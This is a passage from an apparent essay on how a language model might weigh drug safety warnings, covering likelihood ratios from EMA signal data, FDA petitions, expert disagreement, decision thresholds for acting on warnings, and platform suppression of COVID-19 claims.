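Insani and colleagues compared the 101 signals that led the EMA's safety committee to update a label with the 71 that it closed without action. They distinguished four types of evidence: case reports, observational studies, clinical studies, and preclinical work such as animal experiments. At least three types supported 18 of the 101 signals that led to updates, but only two of the 71 closed ones. If a label update stands in for a true warning, the likelihood ratio for having at least three types of evidence is (18/101) ÷ (2/71), or about 6.3.

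| Feature of the signal | Label updated (101) | Closed (71) | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more types of evidence | 18 | 2 | 6.33 | 0.85 |
| Drug at most five years old | 16 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.91 |
| Plausible mechanism | 74 | 28 | 1.86 | 0.44 |
| Event came back when a patient restarted the drug | 34 | 18 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Serious event | 95 | 60 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
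| Disproportionate reporting | 40 | 31 | 0.91 | 1.07 |

The figure of 6.3 is fragile because it depends on two closed signals. With four, it would be 3.2. The 95% confidence interval for 6.3 runs from about 1.5 to 26. Luck has probably inflated the figure, because the ratio for signals with exactly two types of evidence was 0.7, based on 32 signals in the updated group and 31 in the closed group. It would be strange if a second type of evidence made a signal weaker and a third made it much stronger.

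Insani and colleagues also estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The adjusted odds ratios were 7.8 for three or more types of evidence (confidence interval 1.5 to 40.1), 4.2 for a serious event (1.3 to 13.9), 3.9 for a plausible mechanism (1.9 to 8.0) and 3.9 for a drug at most five years old (1.2 to 12.7). Only the estimate for mechanism is reasonably precise.

A model should not multiply its starting odds by these figures. An odds ratio compares signals that have a feature with signals that lack it, so it is usually further from 1 than the likelihood ratio. For example, the odds ratio for seriousness is 4.2, but learning that an event is serious raises the odds by only about a tenth, because 155 of the 172 signals concerned a serious event.

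Decades on the market are no reason to dismiss a new signal that has reached the committee. Signals about new drugs held up somewhat more often as a group, but 54 of the 101 updates concerned drugs more than 15 years old, and the likelihood ratio for drugs of that age is 1.0.

The ratio of 1.9 for mechanism is partly circular. Insani and colleagues counted a mechanism as plausible if the assessors discussed one, even as a hypothesis, and the assessors sometimes rejected a signal because they could not see how the drug would cause the harm. For example, they doubted that adalimumab and infliximab, two drugs for inflammatory disease, caused brain tumours, because the molecules are too large to pass easily from the blood into the brain. The ratio therefore partly reflects how the committee reasoned, which may not match how often mechanisms point to real harms.

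Disproportionate reporting, where a drug and an event appear together in the database more often than expected, did not help tell the two groups apart. Regulators use it to pick out signals in the first place, so it may have been useful mainly before the committee met.

A safety signal is weak evidence on its own. Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, give two examples of false signals. The first linked statins to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but later studies found no extra risk. The second linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. That signal disappeared when researchers compared the inhibitors with other suitable drugs, and later studies suggested that they may even protect the kidneys.

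### A worked example with petitions

The petitions to the FDA show how the ratios would work in practice. Of the 204 decided petitions from outside industry, 23 succeeded and 181 failed, which is a success rate of 11%. Suppose a new petition cites three types of evidence:

23/181 × 6.3 ≈ 0.80, and 0.80 / 1.80 ≈ 45%.

If it also has a plausible mechanism:

0.80 × 1.9 ≈ 1.5, and 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

A petition with neither feature would have a chance of just under 5%.

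The calculation is only an illustration. It takes starting odds from American petitions, many of them about food or devices, and applies ratios from European drug signals that had already passed expert screening. It also assumes that the two features are independent. An animal experiment might supply both the third type of evidence and the mechanism, and multiplying the ratios would then count it twice. The interval around 6.3 is also wide, so three types of evidence could raise the chance to anywhere from 16% to 77%.

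The FDA's refusal letters show more directly what was missing. Chen and colleagues classified 157 refusals on scientific grounds. In 69, the petitioner offered evidence, but the agency disagreed with the interpretation or saw no need for the requested action. In 65, the petitioner offered too little data. One petition relied on individual case reports, personal experience and testimonials, and another on statements from an unnamed speaker. Most of the other refusals concerned problems that existing measures covered or risks that the agency thought were justified by the benefits.

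When a petition is refused for lack of data, the petitioner has not made the case, but the drug may still be unsafe, so a model that learns of the refusal should only modestly lower its estimate of the chance that the warning is sound.

Organizations or physicians filed 17 of the 23 successful petitions, but organizations also filed most of the petitions overall (individuals filed only 44%), so the advantage for professionals is smaller than it looks. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois provide a better comparison, because their status stayed the same while the evidence in their petitions changed. Each won a partial grant, on blood clots from thalidomide (by then back in use for other diseases) and on tendon ruptures from quinolone antibiotics. An academic drug safety group had prepared the data for one petition and Public Citizen for the other. The same offices had earlier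 filed four petitions without any data, and the FDA denied them all, though six petitions are too few to prove much.

### Choosing between experts

People who can't assess the data themselves have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert makes, and how well each answers the other's objections;
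- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- how qualified judges rate them, including through degrees and accreditation;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A layperson often can't check an expert's premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. In early 2001, for instance, anyone could have asked Merck why naproxen should prevent far more heart attacks than aspirin does. Goldman warns that a quick, polished answer is a poor guide, because a coached witness can also give one.

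Counting experts works only if they have reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose each of two specialists endorses 60% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. One endorsement triples the odds that a warning is true. If the second specialist has examined the evidence separately, their endorsement triples the odds again, to nine times the original. If the second always repeats the first, their endorsement leaves the odds unchanged, because they would have agreed whether or not the warning was true. Goldman shows that the same holds for someone who copies only some of the time, as long as they are no more likely to copy a true belief than a false one.

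Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes the general principle that agreement adds no evidence unless it is independent. An expert's followers may know something about the expert's reliability that a layperson doesn't. If so, their decision to follow that expert is itself some evidence.

Goldman's point matters a great deal for language models because the text they learn from is full of copies. A thousand posts that repeat one frightening video deserve little more weight than the video itself. Likewise, if ten health agencies offer reassurance based on the same review, a model should not treat their statements as ten separate findings.

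Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of those with non-profit funding but only 5% of those with drug company funding. Because company-funded analyses rarely reach unfavorable conclusions, a favorable one is weak evidence, and a finding against the sponsor's interest deserves extra weight, as when Merck's own trial found more heart attacks on rofecoxib.

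Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of the five. An ordinary person in 2000 could not check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. Drug warnings are seldom proved right or wrong so clearly, as the argument over David Graham's five drugs shows, and Goldman concedes that laypeople can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror cannot look one up during a trial, but a language model with a search tool often can. The model can also follow more of the technical argument than most jurors, so it is better placed to use the first and last of Goldman's tests, provided it looks for the expert's failures as well as the successes.

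### Can general criteria identify harmful dissent?

Some philosophers have tried to define the kind of dissent that damages science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that dissent from an established claim does so if four conditions all hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks accepted scientific standards.
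3. The research avoids errors that would hurt industry at the cost of more errors that would hurt the public.
4. The harm from those errors falls mostly on different people.

They developed these conditions from attacks on climate scientists, but one of their examples comes from toxicology. Bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, resembles the hormone estrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies linked low doses to harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to estrogen, although an expert panel had advised researchers to choose animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

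Biddle and Leuschner do not judge dissent by the dissenters' motives alone. Researchers who want fame or money can still do good science, and it is very hard to show that someone has no interest in the truth.

The main critics, de Melo-Martín and Intemann, conclude in *The Fight Against Doubt* that the criteria usually proposed for identifying inappropriate dissent are flawed. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, sets out two of their objections. One is that the third condition misses some obvious cases, because people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who claim that childhood vaccines are dangerous, are arguing against the financial interests of drug companies. The other is that the second condition is hard to apply, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. One group discards as noise what another considers the most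 important part of the data.

Simpler tests have similar problems. In *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the book, Furman notes that a ban on experts with a financial stake would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. De Melo-Martín and Intemann considered excluding people who argue in bad faith or lack the right credentials, but found that this would also remove useful criticism. They think societies can tolerate a good deal of bad dissent as long as people trust scientists, and that effort should go into earning that trust.

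Others think the critics gave up too soon. Nash argues in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving harmful dissent alone also has risks, so acting against it is sometimes the best option. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* reduces the criteria to skewed science and effective dissemination to the public.

Miller proposes that dissent is inappropriate if any one of three conditions holds: the process that produced it was politically illegitimate, acting on it would distribute the risk of error unfairly, or it set a standard of evidence outside any reasonable range. An industry experiment on genetically modified corn illustrates the third. Almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn were dead after eight days. In a second experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs.

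Miller acknowledges a problem with his fairness condition. Peter Duesberg's followers believed that AIDS drugs caused the disease, so in their view treatment put patients at unfair risk. Miller's answer is to rely on whichever side's predictions are more likely to reflect knowledge. That is sensible, but it requires people to judge the science before they can apply a test meant to help them judge it.

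Much of this dispute doesn't help a language model judge whether a warning is true, because a claim's truth doesn't depend on whether acting on it would be fair or whether it damages science. Three of Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions concern the consequences of error and who suffers them. Those matter when a model decides what to advise, but only the condition about broken standards bears directly on whether a warning is true. Their account also covers only dissent, but a model should apply the same standards to research that supports the official position, such as a company's badly designed study defending an approved drug.

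### When agreement among experts is good evidence

Miller also argues that experts' agreement probably reflects knowledge if they mean the same things by their terms, if different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and if the people who agree come from varied backgrounds, including the public and private sectors. He argues that the medical consensus that HIV causes AIDS easily meets these conditions.

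In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller argues that the consensus on Bendectin in the late 1980s did not reflect knowledge, so American courts should not have deferred to it. Later studies mostly support the drug's safety, but that doesn't refute Miller, because people can agree on something true for poor reasons.

Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a legal blog critical of the plaintiffs' case, defends the consensus. It reports that for several years roughly half of pregnant women took the drug, yet the rate of birth defects did not change after its withdrawal. If 3% of babies have a major defect without the drug and the drug had doubled that risk, the overall rate would have been 4.5% while half of women took it, and would have fallen by a third after withdrawal. If only a quarter had taken it, the rate would have fallen by a fifth. The unchanged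 rate is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a 7% increase like the one later reported from Quebec, which would have changed the overall rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

### One checklist, four warnings

A short list of questions shows how far a careful reader could have got with four famous warnings before anyone knew the outcome.

| Question | Thalidomide and birth defects, December 1961 | Rofecoxib and heart attacks, February 2001 | Bendectin and birth defects, 1980 | MMR and autism, February 1998 |
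|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone compare people who took it with people who didn't? | Roughly: almost 20% of exposed babies affected, against about 1.5% of all babies | Not with untreated people, but a randomized trial found 20 heart attacks against 4 on naproxen | Yes, and most comparisons were reassuring | No |
| Was the harm very rare otherwise, or did the cases share an unusual pattern? | Yes | No | No | No |
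| Had separate teams found the same thing? | Yes, in West Germany and Australia | Not yet | Only case reports with no common pattern | No |
| Was there a plausible mechanism? | None known | Yes, with some evidence | None established | Yes, but untested |
| Was there a good innocent explanation? | No | Possibly, if naproxen protected the heart | Yes, chance among millions of users | Yes, coincidence of timing |
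| Fair judgment at the time | Almost certainly true | Probably true | A large risk was unlikely | Unproven |

The first two questions are the most useful for telling a sound warning from a false one. The thalidomide warning passes both, and the MMR warning fails both. The rofecoxib warning passes the first, even though heart attacks are common, because a randomized trial is a strong comparison. Bendectin is the only one of the four for which investigators had made several comparisons and mostly found no sign of harm.

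The features that Insani and colleagues studied are much worse at separating true warnings from false ones. The thalidomide warning had fewer than three types of evidence behind it (0.85) and no known mechanism (0.44), but the drug had been on sale for only four years (2.25). Multiplying these ratios gives 0.8, so the features would have made the warning seem slightly less likely to be true. The same calculation gives about 3.5 for rofecoxib, 1.4 for MMR and 0.3 for Bendectin, so it ranks the false warning about MMR above the true one about thalidomide.

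This happens because none of those features reflects how large the excess was or how rare the harm normally is. McBride's figures implied that severe malformations were about 13 times as common after thalidomide. A model that only checked for types of evidence would ignore this, the most important fact in the letter. The ratios may still help to sort the marginal signals that regulators usually see, few of which involve an effect that large.

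Anyone who writes such a checklist today knows how the four cases ended, which gives the checklist an unfair advantage on those cases. They can show how the questions work, but not how often the questions give the right answer. To measure that, someone would have to choose the questions in advance and apply them to many less famous warnings.

### Signs that mislead

Publication in a leading journal did not separate true warnings from false ones. The Lancet published McBride's letter on thalidomide, Wakefield's paper on MMR and the retracted study of hydroxychloroquine. The New England Journal of Medicine published the rofecoxib trial with three heart attacks missing. Strong journals screen out some poor work, but they also favor surprising claims. A model should give much less weight to the journal's name than to whether the study had a comparison group, which the model can usually check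 in the abstract.

Credentials also failed to separate sound warnings from false ones. Wakefield worked at a respected London hospital and Duesberg was a virologist at Berkeley, but both were wrong. Leslie Florence, who correctly linked thalidomide to nerve damage, was a general practitioner. Florence needed no special expertise because the pattern in the four cases was easy to see. Expertise matters more when a claim depends on a difficult analysis that outsiders can't check.

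A conflict of interest can be an excellent warning sign, but only if people know about it. Wakefield's payments from lawyers did not become public until 2004, six years after his paper. A model that searched for his financial interests in 1998 would have found nothing, and might have given his claims more weight. But anyone who read the paper when it was published could see that it had no comparison group.

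McBride and Lenz had both been right about thalidomide, but they testified on opposite sides about Bendectin, so their past success could not settle the argument. A juror who had heard of only one of them might even have been misled by that man's record.

A plausible mechanism is the misleading sign people are most likely to trust, because an explanation makes a claim feel half proved. Wakefield proposed a mechanism by which the MMR vaccine could cause autism, and ivermectin's effect on the virus in a lab dish suggested how it might treat COVID-19. In the rofecoxib dispute, both sides had a plausible mechanism.

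A proposed mechanism deserves more weight when researchers have observed each step in people at ordinary doses. The suspicion about benfluorex met most of that standard in 1997. Most proposed mechanisms fall far short. Even if the ratio of 1.9 applied to them, it would raise a claim's chance of being true from 1% to just under 2%.

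## What it costs to dismiss a true warning or repeat a false one

To decide what to say about a drug safety warning, a language model has to weigh both the probability that the warning is true and the harm of dismissing a true warning or repeating a false one.

### The threshold for acting on a warning

Let p be the chance that a warning is true, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed harm. A model that acts on the warning makes a mistake only if the warning is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A model that does not act has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

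p > F / (F + M).

The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their version, which puts a value on four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. F is the harm that treatment does to someone without the disease, and M is the net good it does to someone who has it. M therefore counts only the harm that acting would prevent. If a user took a drug once last year, M may be close to zero even for a true and frightening warning, because the user is no longer taking the drug.

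If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and if the reverse is true, it is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how missed cases are being weighed against false alarms. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 paper on heart patients, explains that using a threshold of p means treating one missed case as being as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. By that formula, a language model that won't take a warning seriously until it is 95% certain treats one false alarm as being as bad as 19 missed harms, a ratio few people would defend for a painkiller.

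Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but rough estimates are often good enough. If dismissing a true warning does nine times as much harm as repeating a false one, a warning is worth repeating when it has more than a 10% chance of being true. If it does five times as much harm, that threshold rises only to about 17%.

### Different responses need different thresholds

Doctors already demand different levels of certainty for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but wants to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before giving chemotherapy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the idea to other decisions, such as telling a patient about a disease or referring them elsewhere.

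Suppose a drug that prevents strokes is suspected of damaging the liver. Patients could lose days of good health if a true warning is dismissed or a false one is repeated.

| Response | Cost if the warning is false (F) | Harm prevented if it is true (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the concern and the evidence | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Suggest calling the prescriber | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Advise stopping the drug at once | 400 | 100 | 80% |

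At a 10% chance, the model should explain the concern and suggest the call, but it should not advise the user to stop.

The 80% threshold compares stopping the drug with doing nothing, but the user can also call the prescriber. Compared with calling, stopping would prevent only 5 more days of harm if the warning is true and cause 395 more if it is false, so the threshold rises to 395/400, or about 99%. It is this high because a doctor can order a blood test and catch most liver damage early while the patient stays protected against strokes. Calling helps much less if the harm comes on suddenly. Someone whose throat swells after a dose should take no more of the drug and get emergency help.

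### What the patient can take instead

A good substitute lowers how probable a warning must be to justify giving up a drug. Let h be the harm the drug does if the warning is true, and s the extra harm from switching to the substitute. Acting on a false warning then adds harm s, and dismissing a true one adds h − s, so switching does less expected harm when the probability that the warning is true exceeds s/h.

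In the trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, 25 more patients on rofecoxib had serious clot-related events and 21 fewer had complicated gut events. If the two kinds of event are equally bad, switching from rofecoxib to naproxen was worthwhile only if the warning about clots was more than 84% likely to be true (21/25). Naproxen alone was therefore a poor substitute. Adding a stomach-protecting drug that prevented two thirds of the extra gut events would have lowered the threshold to 28% (7/25). It would have been lower still for someone whose pain responded to paracetamol.

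Here p is the chance that the difference in clots between rofecoxib and naproxen was real, whichever drug caused it. Merck's theory that naproxen protected the heart was no reason to stay on rofecoxib, because even if it was true, a patient would have had fewer heart attacks on naproxen.

A parent who refuses a measles vaccine has nothing comparable to switch to, so s is the danger from measles. In rich countries, measles kills at least 1 in 1,000 of the children who catch it. Suppose an unvaccinated child has a 10% chance of ever catching it, which makes s one death per 10,000 children. If a new warning concerned an equally grave harm to one vaccinated child in 20,000, the threshold for refusing would be 200%. No probability can be that high, so even a proven warning would not justify refusing the vaccine. The model should still explain the risk honestly, and regulators should still investigate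 it.

A substitute can change this answer for vaccines too. Acting on the warning about rare clots from AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine was sensible where younger people could get a different vaccine.

The 10% chance of catching measles also depends on what other parents do. One family that refuses the vaccine in a well-vaccinated town runs a fairly small risk. A language model that advises a million families to refuse it could cause the outbreak that makes refusing dangerous. The harm a false alarm does to each user therefore rises with the number of users who follow it.

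### Reports, studies and trust

The threshold rule covers one user and one decision, so it leaves out some of the harm from dismissing a warning. For instance, the user may never report a suspected reaction. If someone with numb feet asks a model whether a new drug could be the cause, and the model answers that numbness is not a known side effect, they may not mention it to a doctor.

When reassurance keeps people from reporting a side effect, the harm takes longer to discover. About eleven months after the FDA licensed the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, the US reporting system had received 15 reports of blocked bowels. If reassurance had prevented half of those reports, and reports had arrived at a steady rate, the system would have taken almost two years to receive 15.

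Reports of drug reactions were slow to appear long before chatbots existed. For withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of four years between launch and the first published report of the reaction, and at least five years in 31% of cases. They suggest that doctors who fail to report suspected reactions may delay withdrawals. But they also found that regulators did not act faster on drugs whose reactions were first reported sooner, so reports help only if somebody follows them up.

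No one knows how often language models discourage people from reporting suspected drug reactions, and there is no established channel for reporting harm from AI advice. A model can avoid most of the harm from discouraging reports by telling users how to report a suspected reaction to the regulator. This takes one sentence, so it makes sense even when there is only a 1% chance that the drug is to blame.

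Dismissing a warning can also prevent the studies that would test it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a drug kills 1 in 10,000 of its million users each year. That chance is too low to justify stopping a useful medicine, but a study of existing medical records might reveal 100 preventable deaths a year. If everyone who asks about the warning hears that the question is settled, fewer people will press for that study.

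Studying a claim can also do harm, because people may think officials believe it. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that some medical organizations questioned how the public might perceive a new US government initiative to expand research into possible vaccine injuries. That worry is reasonable for claims that large studies have already tested, such as a link between MMR and autism, but it is a poor reason not to investigate a new signal.

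The third harm is lost trust. A user who learns that a model dismissed a true warning has good reason to discount its next reassurance, which may be correct. In late 2020, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran survey experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Describing the vaccine's drawbacks openly made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it reduced trust. The experiments measured what people said just after reading a short text, so they don't show how long the added trust would last. They do suggest that candour can reduce vaccinations in the short term, and a model's developer should acknowledge this.

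### The same mistake made a million times

Suppose 1,000 patients each ask a different doctor about a true warning, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing it. About 100 patients will get the wrong answer. If all 1,000 ask the same language model instead, and it also has a 10% chance of dismissing the warning, there is a 10% chance that they all get the wrong answer and a 90% chance that none of them do.

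Suppose 1,000 patients each ask a different doctor about a drug warning, and each doctor has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the patients all ask one model instead, and it has the same chance of giving everyone the same wrong answer, the average is still 100 wrong answers, but the mistake is harder to discover. When 100 doctors are wrong, the other 900 patients keep watching for symptoms and reporting them, and a second opinion will usually expose the error. When the model is wrong, a user who asks it again gets the same answer, and a rival model trained on the same text may not help much either.

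Real doctors are less independent than this because they read the same guidelines. One advantage of a shared mistake is that a developer who finds it can correct it for everyone at once.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a community of researchers to study the effects of shared AI advice. Each team faces a series of yes-or-no choices, such as which animal to test a drug on, and the value of one choice often depends on others. In each round, a team can copy a more successful neighbour, change one of its own choices, or ask an AI system, which can advise on only some of the choices.

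When the AI recommended the same best practice to every team, it helped only if the choices it advised on were largely separate from the teams' other choices and the teams relied on it moderately. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Picking at random from several good recommendations helped only under similar conditions. Advice fitted to each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions.

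The simulation is about research strategy, so it applies to patients only by analogy. A model can give different advice to users in different circumstances, as a doctor in 2001 might have told a patient with heart disease to avoid rofecoxib and one with a history of bleeding ulcers to stay on it. But it shouldn't tell some users at random that a drug is safe and others that it isn't.

### Kevin Zollman's model of early agreement

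The American philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simpler model to show how a group of scientists can agree too soon, and illustrated it with the history of peptic ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that does not easily show the spiral bacterium now known to cause most ulcers. Doctors went on treating ulcers mainly by reducing stomach acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium around 1980. Marshall drank a solution of it, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

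In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two treatments with nearly equal success rates, such as 50% and 50.1%. Each round, every scientist tries only the treatment they currently think is better, 1,000 times. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

An unlucky run of results can make the better treatment look worse. If all the scientists see that run, they may all abandon the treatment, and there will be no new results to correct the mistake. If each scientist sees only the results of two neighbours, some will probably keep testing it. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more likely to end up with the right answer.

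Stubborn scientists can also prevent early agreement, even when everyone sees all the results. But if they are poorly connected as well as stubborn, they may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Zollman concluded that a group's members need to disagree for a while and then agree.

Later work has found that this result holds under narrower conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations with a wider range of parameter values. With ten scientists, raising the better treatment's success rate to 51% cut the sparse network's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the sparse group 100%, but the sparse group took an average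 of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the evidence is scarce or the treatments are hard to tell apart. Even then, they prefer other remedies, such as requiring more data before anyone settles on a theory or having some researchers keep testing the less popular one. They also cite a model in which some scientists are biased and try to sway the rest, and well-connected groups did better than less connected ones.

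Later research casts doubt on the ulcer story. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria already, so Palmer's study can't have been the main reason. Other researchers had also warned about the stain before 1954, and Palmer cited them. Radomski and colleagues add that when a flawed result spreads widely, more people get the chance to criticize it. Their search left out papers in other languages, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who uses ulcers to show that scientists can share too much.

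The model still describes something that could happen, and in drug safety it fits false alarms better than missed harms. In the model, lock-in happens because people stop using the better treatment and so stop producing evidence about it. Something similar happened when Bendectin left the American market, although doctors in Canada could keep studying a version sold there. But when people dismiss a true warning, patients keep taking the drug and evidence keeps accumulating, although somebody still has to notice and report it.

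None of this justifies a language model withholding evidence from users. Its developer can guard against early agreement by making the model's answers show when a question is still open and what result would change them.

### What happened when platforms suppressed claims

Online platforms have tried suppression on a large scale. In March 2020, Facebook said that it removed false claims about cures for COVID-19 but sent theories about the origin of the virus to fact-checkers, because those theories did not directly result in physical harm (*Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps*, 2020). On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, it began removing the claim that COVID-19 was man-made (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a post that Facebook kept updating). The list of "debunked" claims also included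 the claim that vaccines cause autism.

On 26 May 2021, after 107 days, Facebook lifted its ban on the claim that someone had engineered the virus, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Lifting the ban did not show that the claim was true. People also often confused it with the different claim that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. Facebook was wrong to list an unresolved question alongside claims that large studies had refuted. Removing posts that made the claim also did little to protect anyone's health, since the origin of a virus has no bearing on how to treat it.

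In November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, which ran some of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. A former regional director alleged that Ventavia had falsified data and been slow to follow up side effects. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that worked for Facebook, labelled the article "missing context", and some readers who tried to share it received warnings. The BMJ's editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg calling the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". Facebook referred them back to Lead Stories, which stood by its rating.

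Lead Stories had reason to object to the exaggerated conclusions people drew from the BMJ article. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants, and leaving them out could hardly overturn a result of 162 COVID-19 cases on placebo against 8 on the vaccine. But the article reported a whistleblower's allegations with documents to support them, and the label discouraged people from reading it because of conclusions others had drawn. A language model can do better by describing the allegations and explaining how little they could change the trial's main result.

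Fact-checking at this scale can also repeat mistakes. Rosen reports that in March 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts, based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles. Each article led to warnings on roughly 10,000 posts on average, so one mistaken fact-check could put wrong warnings on thousands of posts.

YouTube (2021) extended its ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to all approved vaccines in September 2021, while acknowledging that scientific understanding changes and that personal experience matters in these debates. An early version of its *Medical misinformation policy* barred content that posed a serious risk of harm by contradicting local health authorities or the WHO. It also barred some exaggerated reassurance, such as the claim that a vaccine was guaranteed to prevent COVID-19.

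YouTube retired its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024, according to CBS News. By July 2026, its *Medical misinformation policy* no longer mentioned the WHO as an authority and relied only on local health authorities. The policy still barred the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and it warned that YouTube might take time to catch up with changes in official guidance.

The policy bars claims that vaccines cause chronic side effects, except for rare ones that health authorities recognize. In September 2010, the European Medicines Agency said that the evidence did not yet link the flu vaccine Pandemrix to narcolepsy. If a rule like this had applied then, a video stating the link as fact could have broken it in a country whose authorities had not yet recognized the link, even though the warning was true. The policy's exceptions for personal experience and for discussing particular studies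 would have allowed some videos.

Political pressure may also have affected what YouTube removed. WORLD's *YouTube complied with U.S. censors during COVID, Google says* reports that in September 2025 a lawyer for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told Congress in a letter that the Biden administration had pressed the company over COVID-19 content that did not break its rules. Jamie Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the committee that received the letter, replied that the letter contradicted the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees. Both sides had political reasons for their account.

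### Did suppression work?

The platforms mostly published counts of their own actions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content by July 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and YouTube (2021) reported removing more than 130,000 videos about COVID-19 vaccines. Neither figure shows whether anyone made a better decision. Facebook also said that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the content. The label's effect can't be measured without knowing how often people open similar posts that have no label.

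Independent researchers have found mixed effects. David Broniatowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that Facebook had removed some anti-vaccine content, but total engagement with it did not fall compared with earlier trends. Warning labels look more promising. In experiments with about 14,000 Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that labels reduced both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by roughly a quarter.

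Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 how much different links on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated in early 2021. Unflagged links that raised doubts about vaccines reduced it about 46 times as much in total as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers, mostly because far more people saw them. One widely seen link was an accurate newspaper report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Flagged posts may have had few viewers partly because Facebook was hiding them, so the finding doesn't prove that suppression was useless. But it shows that a model can mislead people with true stories if it leaves out how often such deaths happen without vaccination.

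### The case for suppression

The best argument for suppression starts from the threshold rule. Some claims have almost no chance of being true and would severely harm anyone who acted on them. For example, Facebook removed posts that recommended drinking bleach to cure COVID-19. Suppressing such a claim loses almost nothing, because it prevents no useful reports or studies.

Corrections often arrive too late to be a substitute for removing false posts. The campaign group Avaaz estimated that a sample of false or misleading COVID-19 posts on Facebook had drawn 117 million views, and found that 41% of the sample was still online without a warning label. Views don't measure harm, and Avaaz has reason to pick striking examples because it campaigns for stricter rules. But the newspaper campaign against MMR in south Wales shows that publicity for a false claim can reduce vaccination, and in South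 Africa a president's belief in a refuted theory contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Many of the people harmed, such as babies born with HIV, had no chance to weigh the evidence.

This argument is strong for claims that good studies have refuted and that could quickly cause irreversible harm. It is much weaker for a new warning about a particular product, because nobody yet knows whether the warning is false, and suppressing it may delay the research that would settle the question.

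A platform that removes a video promoting bleach as a COVID-19 cure may stop thousands of people from seeing the claim. But a user who asks a language model about the claim has usually seen it already, so refusing to discuss it only withholds the correction. The model should say clearly that bleach is poisonous and does not cure COVID-19. If the user asks for 500 social media posts recommending bleach as a cure, the model should refuse, because the posts would spread the claim to people who never asked about it.

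## Which official sources a model should follow when they change or conflict

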